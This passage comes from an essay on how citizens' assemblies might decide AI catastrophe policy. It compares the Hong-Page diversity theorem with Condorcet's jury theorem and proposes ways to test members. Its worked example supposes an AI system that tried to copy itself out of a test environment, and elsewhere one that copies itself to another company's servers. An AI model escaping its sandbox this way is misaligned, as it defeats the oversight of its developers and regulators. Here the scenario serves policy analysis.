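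The rule about disagreement also contributes more to the diversity group's failure than the loss of ability does. Without that rule, the group would reach the best answer too. The member with the blind spot might worsen the flawed answer many times, but someone can go directly from the poorer answer to the best one, and with random speaking turns that person will eventually speak first. Nobody changes the best answer once the group has it. On these assumptions, the mistaken member only delays the group, as Landemore says. The same is true of P, R and W if they speak in random order, since P will eventually reach e before W does.

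Landemore and Romaniega differ in what they assume a group does when somebody proposes a change for the worse. Landemore assumes that the others recognise it as worse and reject it, a task she gives to the "oracle" in her account of problem solving. On that assumption, W's proposal to replace e with b fails, W becomes indistinguishable from Q, and T becomes the group's most valuable member. In Romaniega's model, the bad change goes through and can end the discussion.

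Romaniega is right that Landemore assumes this filter without establishing it. He quotes her describing a model that "assumes democratic deliberation itself can weed out the bad input", and says that relying on this without further justification borders on begging the question. But his own rule is too harsh to describe an assembly, because people who disagree in the afternoon can return to the proposal the next morning.

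How much harm an imperfect filter does depends on whether its errors repeat. Suppose that P, R and W speak in that order, and that each time W argues for b over e, the group has an independent 30% chance of being persuaded. On average, the group goes round the cycle less than half an extra time before P takes it to f. If W's argument works every time, the group never reaches f. Landemore's "at most delay" fits occasional confusion fairly well, but not a mistake that people keep finding convincing.

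Landemore considers very incompetent members in her defence of lotteries. She imagines a population in which 25% are "really incompetent", with white supremacists as her example, and an assembly of 50 people drawn by lot every four years. The probability that such people form a majority in any one draw is 0.0038%. The risk of at least one such assembly would reach 50% after 72,924 years.

This calculation is right if incompetent members can do harm only by outvoting the others, but in relay search one incompetent member is enough to do harm. The chance that an assembly of 50 drawn from the same population has no incompetent members is about one in 1.8 million. Even if 1% of the population would make a particular mistake, an assembly of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one person who would make it. Organisers should therefore expect breaches of the never-worse rule, and the important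 question is whether the other members will catch them.

### What a breach looks like when the subject is AI

Suppose an assembly has provisionally agreed that outside inspectors must test each new frontier AI system and may block its release. One member argues fluently that inspections would slow American companies and let China win, and that companies' own published safety reports would be enough. The assembly switches to safety reports. If inspection was the better policy, the members have dropped a sound answer for a more persuasive one, which is W's move from e to b.

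To the members, this would feel like progress, because they have heard a new argument and changed their minds. Unlike the residents of Wooster Square, an assembly on AI catastrophe can't try a policy and count the harm afterwards, and the experts it consults may disagree. How often lay people recognise a better answer is an empirical question that the mathematics can't settle.

Compromise can also cause a breach. To win over the last few doubters, the assembly might change "must pass an outside test before release" to "should undergo appropriate testing". Most members may think the policy is still the same, although a company could now satisfy it with almost anything. The assembly could also make the opposite mistake and replace a workable licensing scheme with a total ban that no country could enforce.

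A member who sees that the new policy is worse but says nothing does not make any answer worse. But that member has stopped contributing improvements, so P has in effect become another Q. If nobody else can see the flaw, that silence can harm the group as much as another member's mistake.

Some reversals happen because members have different priorities, and therefore different value functions, rather than because someone made a mistake. A member who cares more about economic growth than about a small risk of extinction might rank safety reports above inspections and be right by their own standards. The group could then keep returning to the same answers even though every member follows the never-worse rule as they see it. Before calling a change a breach of the rule, an organiser has to say what the answers are supposed to achieve, such as the largest reduction in the chance of catastrophe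 at an acceptable cost.

Stopping people from ever considering a worse answer would also be a mistake. Consider again the two members who get stuck on d, but suppose that one of them would go straight from b to f. If a third person mistakenly persuades the group to exchange d for b, and the member who would go to f speaks next, the group moves from 60 to 100 because of the error. Similar benefits have appeared in simulations. In *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* (2023), simulated agents in a network searched for good solutions to simple and complex problems. The group could do better when messages contained errors, or when agents were reluctant to adopt other agents' solutions unless these were substantially better than their own. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* suggests that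 noise and stubbornness help because they can keep the group considering several solutions for longer before it agrees on one.

These benefits are a reason to let bad ideas into an assembly's discussion, but not to adopt them as its final recommendation. An assembly can separate discussion from adoption by requiring a majority to approve every change to its current proposal. W could then argue for safety reports but couldn't impose them. P and R would also need a majority, so their improvements would fail unless most of the others recognised them as improvements. Most members would therefore need to tell which of two answers is better, but would no longer need to find good answers themselves.

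## How the condition differs from being right more than half the time

Condorcet's jury theorem is about the ability to tell which of two answers is better. Someone can have that ability without having a high floor or following the never-worse rule, and vice versa, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other. The Hong-Page theorem also doesn't apply to questions with only two possible answers.

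### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose that n people vote between two options, one of them correct, and that n is odd, so there are no ties. Each person votes correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

P(majority correct) = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over all k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters, the sum has two terms, p³ for a unanimous correct vote and 3p²(1 − p) for a correct vote of two to one. If p is 0.55, they add up to about 0.575, so three such voters are slightly more reliable than one.

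A majority of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. If each person is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further.

Adding two voters to an odd-numbered group shows why one half is the dividing line. The newcomers can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote. Both must be right to reverse a wrong majority, and both must be wrong to reverse a right one. If each voter has probability p of being right, the ratio of helpful reversals to harmful ones is p to 1 − p, so the newcomers help if p is above one half and do harm if it is below.

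Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. Their majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. No real electorate is that reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute this implausible result mainly to the assumption that people vote independently.

### Members of unequal accuracy

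The classic theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), large groups still approach certainty if everyone's accuracy is above some fixed level higher than one half, such as 51%. Even an average above one half is enough, so many members can be worse than a coin toss.

But when members differ in accuracy, a bigger group is not always better. If someone who is right 90% of the time joins two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time.

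In a small group, the majority can also be less accurate than the average member, even when average accuracy is above one half. An earlier version of Grim and colleagues' paper on the circle simulation states the theorem in terms of average accuracy. It says that if the average is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than an individual with that average accuracy. But if one person is always right and two are right 28% of the time, their average is 52% and their majority is right only 48% of the time. In an assembly of 101 independent voters, this problem disappears once the average reaches 51%.

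### Independence and shared evidence

Votes are independent if knowing whether one member was right doesn't help you predict whether another was. Secret ballots can't guarantee this. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The government forbids them to talk to each other, but they all read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one economist is wrong, the figures were probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong too. Members of an AI assembly who have all heard the same company presentation are in a similar position.

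Dietrich (2008) explains in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that holding the shared influences fixed can restore independence but creates a new problem. When people vote on one particular question with its particular evidence, their votes may well be independent, because the remaining differences come from private causes, such as who slept badly. But then they have to be right more often than wrong on that very question. To know whether they are, an observer would have to know whether the evidence is misleading, which practically requires knowing the answer already.

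The alternative is to consider a whole class of questions, such as all criminal trials. Misleading evidence is presumably the exception, so jurors are probably right in most trials. But the quality of the evidence varies from trial to trial, so jurors tend to be right or wrong together. One can therefore justify assuming either competence or independence, but rarely both.

Dietrich also argues that incompetence across a whole class of questions would be unstable, because people who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse all their judgments. This seems reasonable for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody gets that feedback about AI catastrophe, so people could be wrong most of the time for years without noticing.

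Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution lets accuracy vary with the evidence. They require only that accuracy exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still more accurate than smaller ones, but no group becomes infallible.

For example, suppose the evidence about AI systems is sound two times out of three and otherwise misleading. Members are right 65% of the time when it is sound and 35% of the time when it is misleading, so their overall accuracy is 55%. If their votes were independent, a majority of 101 such members would be right 84% of the time. Because they share the same evidence, the majority is right only about 67% of the time. Adding members cannot raise this above two thirds, because the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

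An influential speaker can do similar damage. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) uses a standard model in which each voter follows an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgment. If the leader is wrong, a voter whose own judgment is right 55% of the time votes correctly with probability (1 − π) × 0.55, which falls below one half once π exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In a large assembly of such voters, one trusted but mistaken expert could turn a probably correct majority into a probably wrong one, even if nine in ten voters ignored the expert.

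Karge also uses this model to work out when diversity beats ability in a vote. A group is more diverse if its members follow the leader less often, and more able if its margin is larger. The margin is the average probability of choosing the correct option minus that of choosing a wrong one. If the margin is 10 percentage points and the chance of following a leader who is wrong is 5%, raising the margin by one point improves the group's guaranteed chance of success as much as cutting the chance of following by about 0.86 points. Diversity and ability therefore matter about equally in this example, which is a much more modest result than Hong and Page's.

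### The two requirements compared

| | Capability condition | Above-half accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of question | Many possible answers, some better than others | Two possible answers, one of them correct |
| What is measured | Where a person ends up from each starting answer | How often a person's vote is correct |
| Who must pass | Everyone must follow the never-worse rule, but one high floor is enough to protect the group | Everyone in the classic theorem, but only the average in a large group |
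| Effect of one weak member | Mostly delay, unless that member makes answers worse | Very little in a large group |
| Effect of a shared error | The group is stuck unless somebody sees a way out | The majority is wrong unless most members see through the error |

A single bad member does much less harm in voting than in relay search. If one person in an assembly of 101 is always wrong and the others are right 55% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls only from about 84% to 82%. In relay search, one member who repeats a single mistake can keep the whole group cycling through the same solutions.

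A group can overcome an error that almost everyone shares more easily by searching for an answer together than by voting. One person who can improve on the group's current answer is enough to move the search forward if the others accept the improvement, whereas in a group of 101 that person would lose a vote 100 to 1.

The threshold of one half applies only to questions with two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem, due to Christian List and Robert Goodin, for choosing among several options by plurality. Voters then only need to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With four policies on the ballot, a 30% chance of choosing the correct one could be enough if no wrong policy had more than a 25% chance of being chosen. This brings the jury theorem closer to policy questions, but voters still choose from a fixed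 list, whereas people searching for a solution can improve an option or add a better one.

### Why the Hong-Page theorem needs more than two options

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark 2014) shows that the assumptions of the Hong-Page theorem cannot all hold when a group considers only two options, as deliberative assemblies often do.

The proof is short. Call the right answer r and the wrong answer w. With two answers, there are only four possible solvers.

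| Solver | Starting from w | Starting from r | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | r | r | No, because no solver may always find the best answer |
| Always wrong | w | w | No, because this solver makes r worse |
| Always switches | r | w | No, because this solver makes r worse |
| Never changes the answer | w | r | Yes |

The only solver allowed is the one who never changes the answer, so nobody in the pool can improve on w. This contradicts the diversity condition, which requires somebody who can.

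In symbols, the never-worse rule gives φ(r) = r for every solver φ. By the difficulty assumption, each solver fails to reach r from some starting point. That starting point can't be r, so it must be w, and therefore φ(w) = w. This contradicts the diversity condition, which requires φ(w) ≠ w for at least one solver.

Dropping one assumption doesn't help much. Without the difficulty assumption, the pool could contain somebody who is always right, but that person wouldn't need the others. Without the never-worse rule, the pool could contain people who talk the group out of the right answer. Without the diversity condition, a group that starts with the wrong answer might have nobody who can correct it.

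Adding a third option makes the assumptions compatible. Suppose an assembly can choose no rules, voluntary tests or compulsory inspection, worth 0, 60 and 100. One member can move the group from no rules to voluntary tests, but no further. Another can't improve on no rules, but can move the group from voluntary tests to compulsory inspection. Neither can always find the best policy alone, and neither makes any policy worse. Together they always reach compulsory inspection.

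Adding "not sure" as an answer to a factual question doesn't work the same way. One member might move the group from "safe" to "not sure", and another from "not sure" to "dangerous". Both moves improve the answer if the system is dangerous and worsen it if the system is safe, so a capable judge of facts has to move in different directions depending on the evidence.

The two-option result also applies to Landemore's best-known illustration, *Twelve Angry Men*. The jurors must choose between guilty and not guilty, so the Hong-Page theorem can't explain how they reach a better verdict. Landemore could fairly reply that the jurors are searching through many possible accounts of the crime, and that their verdict follows from the account they settle on. But then her argument applies to an AI assembly only if the members do similar work before they vote, for example by comparing explanations of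 why a system behaved strangely.

In the 2015 journal version, Weymark concludes that the theorem can't support the epistemic case for inclusive deliberation on binary decisions. This conclusion is narrow enough to be compatible with Barrett's view, in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), that critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. It also leaves open whether diverse groups do well on yes-or-no questions for some other reason. Duijf studies that question in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (2025), using a different model in which small deliberating groups draw on various sources of evidence.

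### Good at policy, bad at spotting danger

Two invented assembly members show how far apart the two abilities can be. The assembly is choosing among five policies:

| Policy | Value |
| --- | --- |
| No rules | 0 |
| Warning labels | 20 |
| Voluntary tests | 40 |
| Outside inspectors who can block a release | 80 |
| Inspectors and licensing | 100 |

One member is a retired factory inspector who distrusts companies that check their own work. Whatever policy the others propose, she asks who will inspect the company from outside and who can shut the system down. She therefore moves the group from any of the three weakest policies to outside inspectors and leaves the two strongest alone, so her floor is 80.

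However, she judges each AI system by its accident record, and new systems have almost no record. In a test with 20 systems, ten of them dangerous, she recognises only two of the dangerous ones and wrongly calls three of the safe ones dangerous. She is right about 9 of the 20, or 45%.

Another member is a software tester who correctly judges eight of the dangerous systems and eight of the safe ones, an accuracy of 80%. But he thinks adults can look after themselves once they've been warned. If the assembly has no rules, he suggests warning labels, and if it already has warning labels, he sees no need for anything else, so his floor is 20.

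An assembly of 101 people like the inspector would always choose a good policy, but if it had to vote on individual systems, it would miss almost every dangerous one. An assembly of 101 people like the tester would recognise almost all the dangerous systems and might then put warning labels on them.

The inspector can do well on policy because outside inspection lets somebody better placed than she is judge whether a system is dangerous. Her floor is high only if inspection is a reasonable policy whether or not a particular system is dangerous. If inspections were ruinously expensive and almost all systems were harmless, the same habit would give her a lower floor.

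### Why overall accuracy misleads about rare disasters

Half the systems in that test were dangerous. If dangerous systems are much rarer in practice, a person can judge nearly all systems correctly and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

Suppose that 1% of AI systems are dangerous. Each voter recognises 40% of the dangerous systems and correctly clears 90% of the safe ones. A voter's overall accuracy is:

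0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.895

Each voter is right 89.5% of the time, which looks far better than the theorem requires, but has only a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous system. When a system is dangerous, a majority of the 101 voters recognises the danger only about 2% of the time.

| | One voter | Majority of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous systems recognised | 40% | About 2% |
| Safe systems cleared | 90% | Almost 100% |
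| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | About 99% |

Voting makes the group more accurate overall but much worse at recognising danger. The group's 99% accuracy is no better than that of someone who says "safe" every time.

Overall accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that missing a dangerous system does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm. Among 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and the majority misses about 98 of them, which does as much harm as 98,000 false alarms. A body that called every system dangerous would raise 9,900 false alarms and miss nothing. It would be right only 1% of the time but do about a tenth as much harm as the majority.

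For a simple majority to be reliable, voters' accuracy therefore has to exceed one half in each state of the world: when the system is dangerous and when it is safe. In Dietrich's notation, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

p = P(safe) × p(safe) + P(dangerous) × p(dangerous)

A voter's accuracy is p(safe) when the system is safe and p(dangerous) when it is dangerous. If danger is rare, p(dangerous) has almost no effect on the voter's overall accuracy, p. Dietrich's version of the theorem for a whole class of questions requires both p(safe) and p(dangerous) to be above one half, at least on average across the voters. It also requires the votes to be independent within each state.

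The wording of the question can make this harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "incredible truths". A panel may easily recognise that the climate will warm, but most members could wrongly say no when asked whether it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. Similarly, people may be more likely to recognise that a system is dangerous than that it will copy itself to another company's servers within a year. The encyclopedia adds that overall accuracy can stay above one half because very specific truths are unlikely, but a panel with that accuracy could still fail to recognise an unlikely catastrophe.

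The 40% voters say "dangerous" four times as often about dangerous systems as about safe ones, so their votes still carry a lot of information that simple majority rule throws away. The assembly could instead raise the alarm whenever at least 25 of its 101 members voted "dangerous". If the votes were independent within each state, it would then raise the alarm about more than 99.9% of dangerous systems and fewer than one in 10,000 safe ones. If a single vote were enough, it would raise the alarm about practically every safe system.

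The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the best rule for a two-option decision can require less than a majority. But the organisers would have to set the threshold before the vote, knowing roughly how often members recognise real dangers and how often they raise false alarms. A low threshold also doesn't help if everyone has seen the same reassuring evidence. If that evidence cuts each member's chance of recognising a danger to 10%, the assembly will almost never reach 25 votes.

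Asking people for a probability instead of a vote doesn't avoid the problem either, because their errors may not cancel out when the danger is unlikely. If the true probability is 1%, an estimate can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by as many as 99. A few very high guesses can raise the average a lot. The median is less sensitive to them, but it will still be wrong if most people make the same mistake.

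### Which test to use

The right test depends on what the assembly's members will actually do.

- If they vote on a yes-or-no question, test them on cases where the answer is yes and separately on cases where it is no. Under simple majority rule, their average accuracy should be above one half on both. The organisers should also check whether people make their mistakes independently, because a high average is worth much less if everyone is wrong about the same cases.
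- If they search for a policy, test them against the never-worse rule and the floor. A good score on yes-or-no questions can't replace these tests.
- If they draft a policy and then vote on it, use both kinds of test. A few members who do well at searching may be enough for the drafting, but most members need to do well at judging changes.

Drafting and then voting is probably the most common arrangement, and it can require members to be quite accurate. Suppose a 101-member assembly votes on ten changes to its draft, and all the votes are independent. If each member judges a change correctly 55% of the time, the assembly has only about an 18% chance of getting all ten right. At 60% the chance is about 82%, and at 65% it is about 99%.

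The test should include both improvements and changes for the worse, and score members on each separately. If nine changes in ten are improvements, a member who approves everything is right 90% of the time but would also approve the amendment that takes away the inspectors' power to block a release.

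## Setting an AI question on which people can be tested

A test of the capability condition begins with choosing a question and scoring its possible answers, before testing any people. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether a person has moved from a worse answer to a better one.

### The procedure

1. Write the question. Say who is deciding, what they know and what a good answer has to achieve.
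2. List the possible answers, including bad ones that many people find attractive. Ask some lay people for suggestions, so that the list doesn't depend entirely on the organisers' imagination.
3. Score every answer before anyone takes the test.
4. Choose c, the minimum acceptable value for a person's floor, and write down the reason for it.
5. Start each person from several different answers. Present each one as the group's current proposal and ask whether they would keep it or replace it. Repeat the question after every replacement until they keep what they have.
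6. Record every step, the answer where the person stopped, and any step to an answer with a lower score.

Suppose a company's newest AI system has tried to copy itself out of a test environment, and a regulator must decide what to require before the company releases it. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Answer | Invented score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Release the system as planned | 0 |
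| B | Ban all such systems, with nobody to enforce the ban | 20 |
| C | Make the company publish its own safety report (current policy) | 30 |
| D | Have the regulator review the company's test records | 60 |
| E | Have outside inspectors repeat the tests, with the power to block release | 80 |
| F | Do E, then release the system in stages that the inspectors can halt | 100 |

At least one starting point has to be a good answer. A person who starts only from A can't break the never-worse rule on the first step, because nothing on the list is worse than A.

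Memory makes it hard to test the same person from several starting points. Someone who thinks of outside inspectors when starting from A will probably remember them when starting from B, so the second result is weak evidence of where B alone would have led. Organisers can leave a week between starts, or write several similar questions and use one starting point for each. The second method is quicker, but a difference between two results may come from the questions rather than the starting points.

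### Scoring answers without a catastrophe

The third step is the main obstacle. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so no outcome can show that E deserves a score of 80 and C only 30. Organisers have to base the scores on something else, and the three obvious candidates are past AI incidents, forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and expert ratings.

Investigators have often established the causes of past incidents. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. An organiser could ask what the company should have required before testing on public roads, and score "a second person in the car" above "a reminder to stay alert".

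Even here, the score is partly a guess, since nobody can rerun that evening with a second person in the car. People who recognise the case will also know what went wrong, so the organiser has to disguise it or choose a more obscure one. A more serious problem is that such questions may favour people who always wait for the first accident and then fix its cause, because society survived every incident on record and could learn from it. That habit would be disastrous if the first accident were irreversible.

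Once a forecasting question resolves, people's answers can be checked against a real outcome instead of an imagined one. For example, the Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An organiser could have asked people in late 2025 how high the score would be a year later, given some a starting figure of 5% and others 80%, and then checked who moved closer to the result.

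The question must specify which result counts. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, a prediction market about the end of 2026, counts only official releases from the index's makers, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% as the highest score so far. A forecast of 16% would look excellent against that figure but poor against Anthropic's. The Center also paired the newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model work as an agent, so the score depends partly on the test's set-up.

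The outcome also depends on human judgment. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators compare the AI's work on 240 projects with a professional's. And a correct forecast of the score may show little understanding of what the score means. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not imply that AI could do a whole job.

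A single forecast can also make good reasoning look bad. In early February 2026, traders on Manifold gave a probability of about 11% to a best score between 40% and 50%, and about two thirds to a lower score. Someone who agreed with them could have weighed the evidence sensibly and still been far from 41.3%. Organisers need many questions to separate skill from luck. They also need a different test for policy, because someone who can predict how fast AI will improve may not know what to do about it.

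### Expert ratings and the TASTE benchmark

Of the three substitutes, only expert ratings can be applied directly to the policies an assembly would consider. But experts disagree, and a study of AI safety research gives some idea of how much.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They used human judgment in place of a correct answer because the value of such research is hard to verify. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four researchers gave scores separately, discussed their disagreements in two pairs, and then revised their scores.

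The final benchmark contains 92 pairs drawn from 50 of the proposals. Each pair's label, which marks one proposal as better, comes from a single researcher. A pair was included only if that researcher reported strong confidence in the scores after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. To calculate this, Baig and colleagues took scores at random from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the person behind the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

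These figures describe the pairs that survived the filtering. Across all confidence levels, researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to a coin toss, and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgments that were revised after discussion and held with strong confidence.

An organiser who marks lay answers against such labels has to allow for errors in the labels. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that a person picks it with probability a, that the label is right with probability k, and that their errors are independent. Then:

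agreement = a × k + (1 − a) × (1 − k)

If two experts are equally accurate and agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A lay person who always picked the better proposal would therefore score only 87%, and one who scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. If the experts agreed 53% of the time, each would be right about 62% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 62%.

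This calculation overrates the experts if they share mistakes, because a shared mistake raises their agreement without making them more accurate. Ten researchers from two organisations in one field may well share some mistakes.

Marking should also take into account why people disagree. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal. They attributed 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Misreading a policy is a mistake, but a lay person who gives more weight to cost than the experts do may just have different values.

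An organiser can copy the filtering, but it removes the pairs on which experts are unsure, and an assembly on AI catastrophe would spend much of its time on choices of that kind. The closest parallel to rival policies on one question is a pair of proposals written in response to the same prompt. For these pairs, requiring a gap of two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18.

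Experts can agree and still be wrong about what would work. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests AI agents' choices against later outcomes, notes that judgments of research ideas often flip once someone carries them out. Speed may contribute to these errors. The researchers in the TASTE study had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals before the discussions, or about six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the set-up provided too few resources for a considered opinion.

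An expert may also rate the same thing differently on different occasions. *Diversity and Democracy*, by Holman, Berger and colleagues, describes a study in which Robert Hodgson had judges at a California wine competition taste the same wine several times without knowing it was the same one. A judge's scores for one wine typically varied by about four points on a twenty-point scale. Only about a tenth of the judges were consistent in a given year, and they were no more likely than the others to be consistent the next year. An organiser can run the same check on experts with little effort by putting one policy on their list twice, in different words.

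### Choosing c and reading the results

Three values of c seem natural: the value of a random answer, the value of existing policy, and the floor of experts.

A random answer in the invented example is worth 48.3 on average. This looks like a modest standard, but it depends on the length of the list. If the organiser adds four absurd policies worth 0, the average falls to 29 although nobody has become more capable. It also depends on how many answers people have seen. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, Reijula and Kuorikoski give the expected value of the best of k random answers:

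100 − 100/(k + 1)

A person who hears three random proposals and recognises the best one will therefore average 75 instead of 50, without proposing anything themselves.

Existing policy is worth 30 in the example and, unlike a random answer, keeps that value whatever else is on the list. Beating the status quo can also be harder than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) made forecasts about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. But in a country with no AI rules, existing policy might be worth 0, and everyone would pass.

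The floor of experts is used for a different question, which is whether replacing experts with lay people would lower the standard. To find it, the organiser has to give experts the same test, and the lowest stopping point can fall but not rise as more experts take part. The floor also depends on which experts are chosen. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI, with the rest coming from each expert's own uncertainty. If experts supply both the scores and the standard, the test may also be circular.

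The completed sheet shows how much depends on the choice. In it, three people start from A, B, C and E, and the experts' floor is 80. The people and all the results are invented.

| | Ana | Ben | Cora |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From A (0) | D (60) | C (30) | E, then D (60) |
| From B (20) | D (60) | E, then F (100) | D (60) |
| From C (30) | Stays at C, then D (60) | Stays at C (30) | D (60) |
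| From E (80) | Stays at E (80) | F (100) | D (60) |
| Lowest stopping point | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Steps for the worse | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Passes if c = 30 (existing policy) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passes if c = 48.3 (random answer) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Passes if c = 80 (experts) | No | No | No |

(Ana first said that she would keep C, then changed her mind before the tester had moved on. Organisers need a rule for such cases, and here the sheet counts her final answer.)

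Ana and Ben have the same average, but Ben twice stops at the company's own safety report. Cora's results show why the tester should record every step. Starting from A, she gains 60 points overall, but along the way she replaces outside inspectors with a review of the company's records. She makes the same mistake starting from E.

Ben has the lowest stopping point of the three, but he is the only one who ever finds F. Ana gets stuck at D, and whether Ben could help her depends on what he does when he starts there, which nobody has tested. A second round of testing should start each person from the answers where the others stopped.

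For choosing an assembly, existing policy seems the best value of c. If that policy is close to the bottom of the scale, the organisers could instead use the policy of a country with working rules. A random answer is too easy to manipulate, and the Hong-Page theorem doesn't require anyone to match the experts. The experts' results are still worth printing for comparison.

The scores can matter as much as c. Suppose a second panel of experts swaps the scores of D and E because it expects inspections to be slow and easy to evade. Cora's two mistakes disappear, and her average rises from 60, the lowest of the three, to 80, the highest. A swap like this is quite likely, since researchers in the TASTE study disagreed with almost a quarter of the labels even after filtering. The organiser should recalculate the sheet with each expert's scores and count a step as a mistake only if nearly all the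 experts rank the new answer lower.

### Whether ability carries over to the real question

A good result on test questions is useful only if it predicts how well a person will do on the real question. In Hong and Page's circle simulation, a good test result would predict almost nothing, because success there is mostly luck.

Grim and colleagues changed this by smoothing the landscape. They gave random values to only some points and joined these with straight lines, so good answers tended to lie near other good answers. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points given random values. The same search rules kept succeeding on smoothed landscapes, because a step of one place lets a solver walk up any slope and a step of twelve can carry it across a valley. The best solvers on one landscape therefore tended to be among the best on the next.

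Holman and colleagues measured the effect by correlating solvers' performance on the two halves of a landscape. A correlation of 0 means that performance on the first half does not predict performance on the second, and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly.

| Smoothing factor | Correlation between halves | Better team of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (original model) | 0.09 | Random |
| 1 | 0.78 | Random |
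| 2 | 0.93 | Random |
| 3 | 0.95 | Random |
| 4 | 0.96 | Roughly equal |
| 8 | 0.95 | Top scorers |

A little smoothing makes past performance a good guide, but random teams still beat teams of top scorers at smoothing factors from 1 to 3. So even if a test measures a real and lasting ability, it doesn't follow that an assembly should consist of the top scorers. Their advantage on smoother landscapes was small, and Grim and colleagues found that it could reverse when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths.

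Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, changed the task in a different way so that ability could help. They added a staircase of rising values to the random circle, and only solvers with the right combination of steps could climb it. Teams of top scorers generally did better when the group was small and the staircase needed few different steps. Random teams caught up in groups of more than ten, and had a slight advantage when the groups were large and the staircase was complex.

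Another of their simulations, in which each answer is a string of yes-or-no decisions, supports testing people from several starting answers. Teams of top scorers did well when the group started from the same answer as the individual tests and searched in the same order, but they lost their advantage when the starting answer and the order varied. Likewise, a person who scores well from one starting answer may have a rule that happens to suit that answer.

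In all these models, skill at finding better answers carries over from the test to the real problem when the two share a structure that a search rule can exploit. But the models leave out skill at recognising better answers, which matters a great deal in an assembly. As Holman and colleagues note, the solvers always know whether a step leads to a higher value. The simulations therefore do not show whether skill at recognising better answers also carries over.

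In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a similar result from a survey of predictions for 2025. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. An organiser therefore can't settle the disagreement about catastrophe by listening to whoever did best on short-term questions. Forecasting skill may still carry over to long-term questions, since nobody yet knows whose long-term views are right.

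Organisers can at least check whether their test measures anything stable. They can split the questions in half, as Holman and colleagues split the landscape, and see whether people who do well on one half also do well on the other. If they don't, the results are mostly luck and the test is useless for choosing members.

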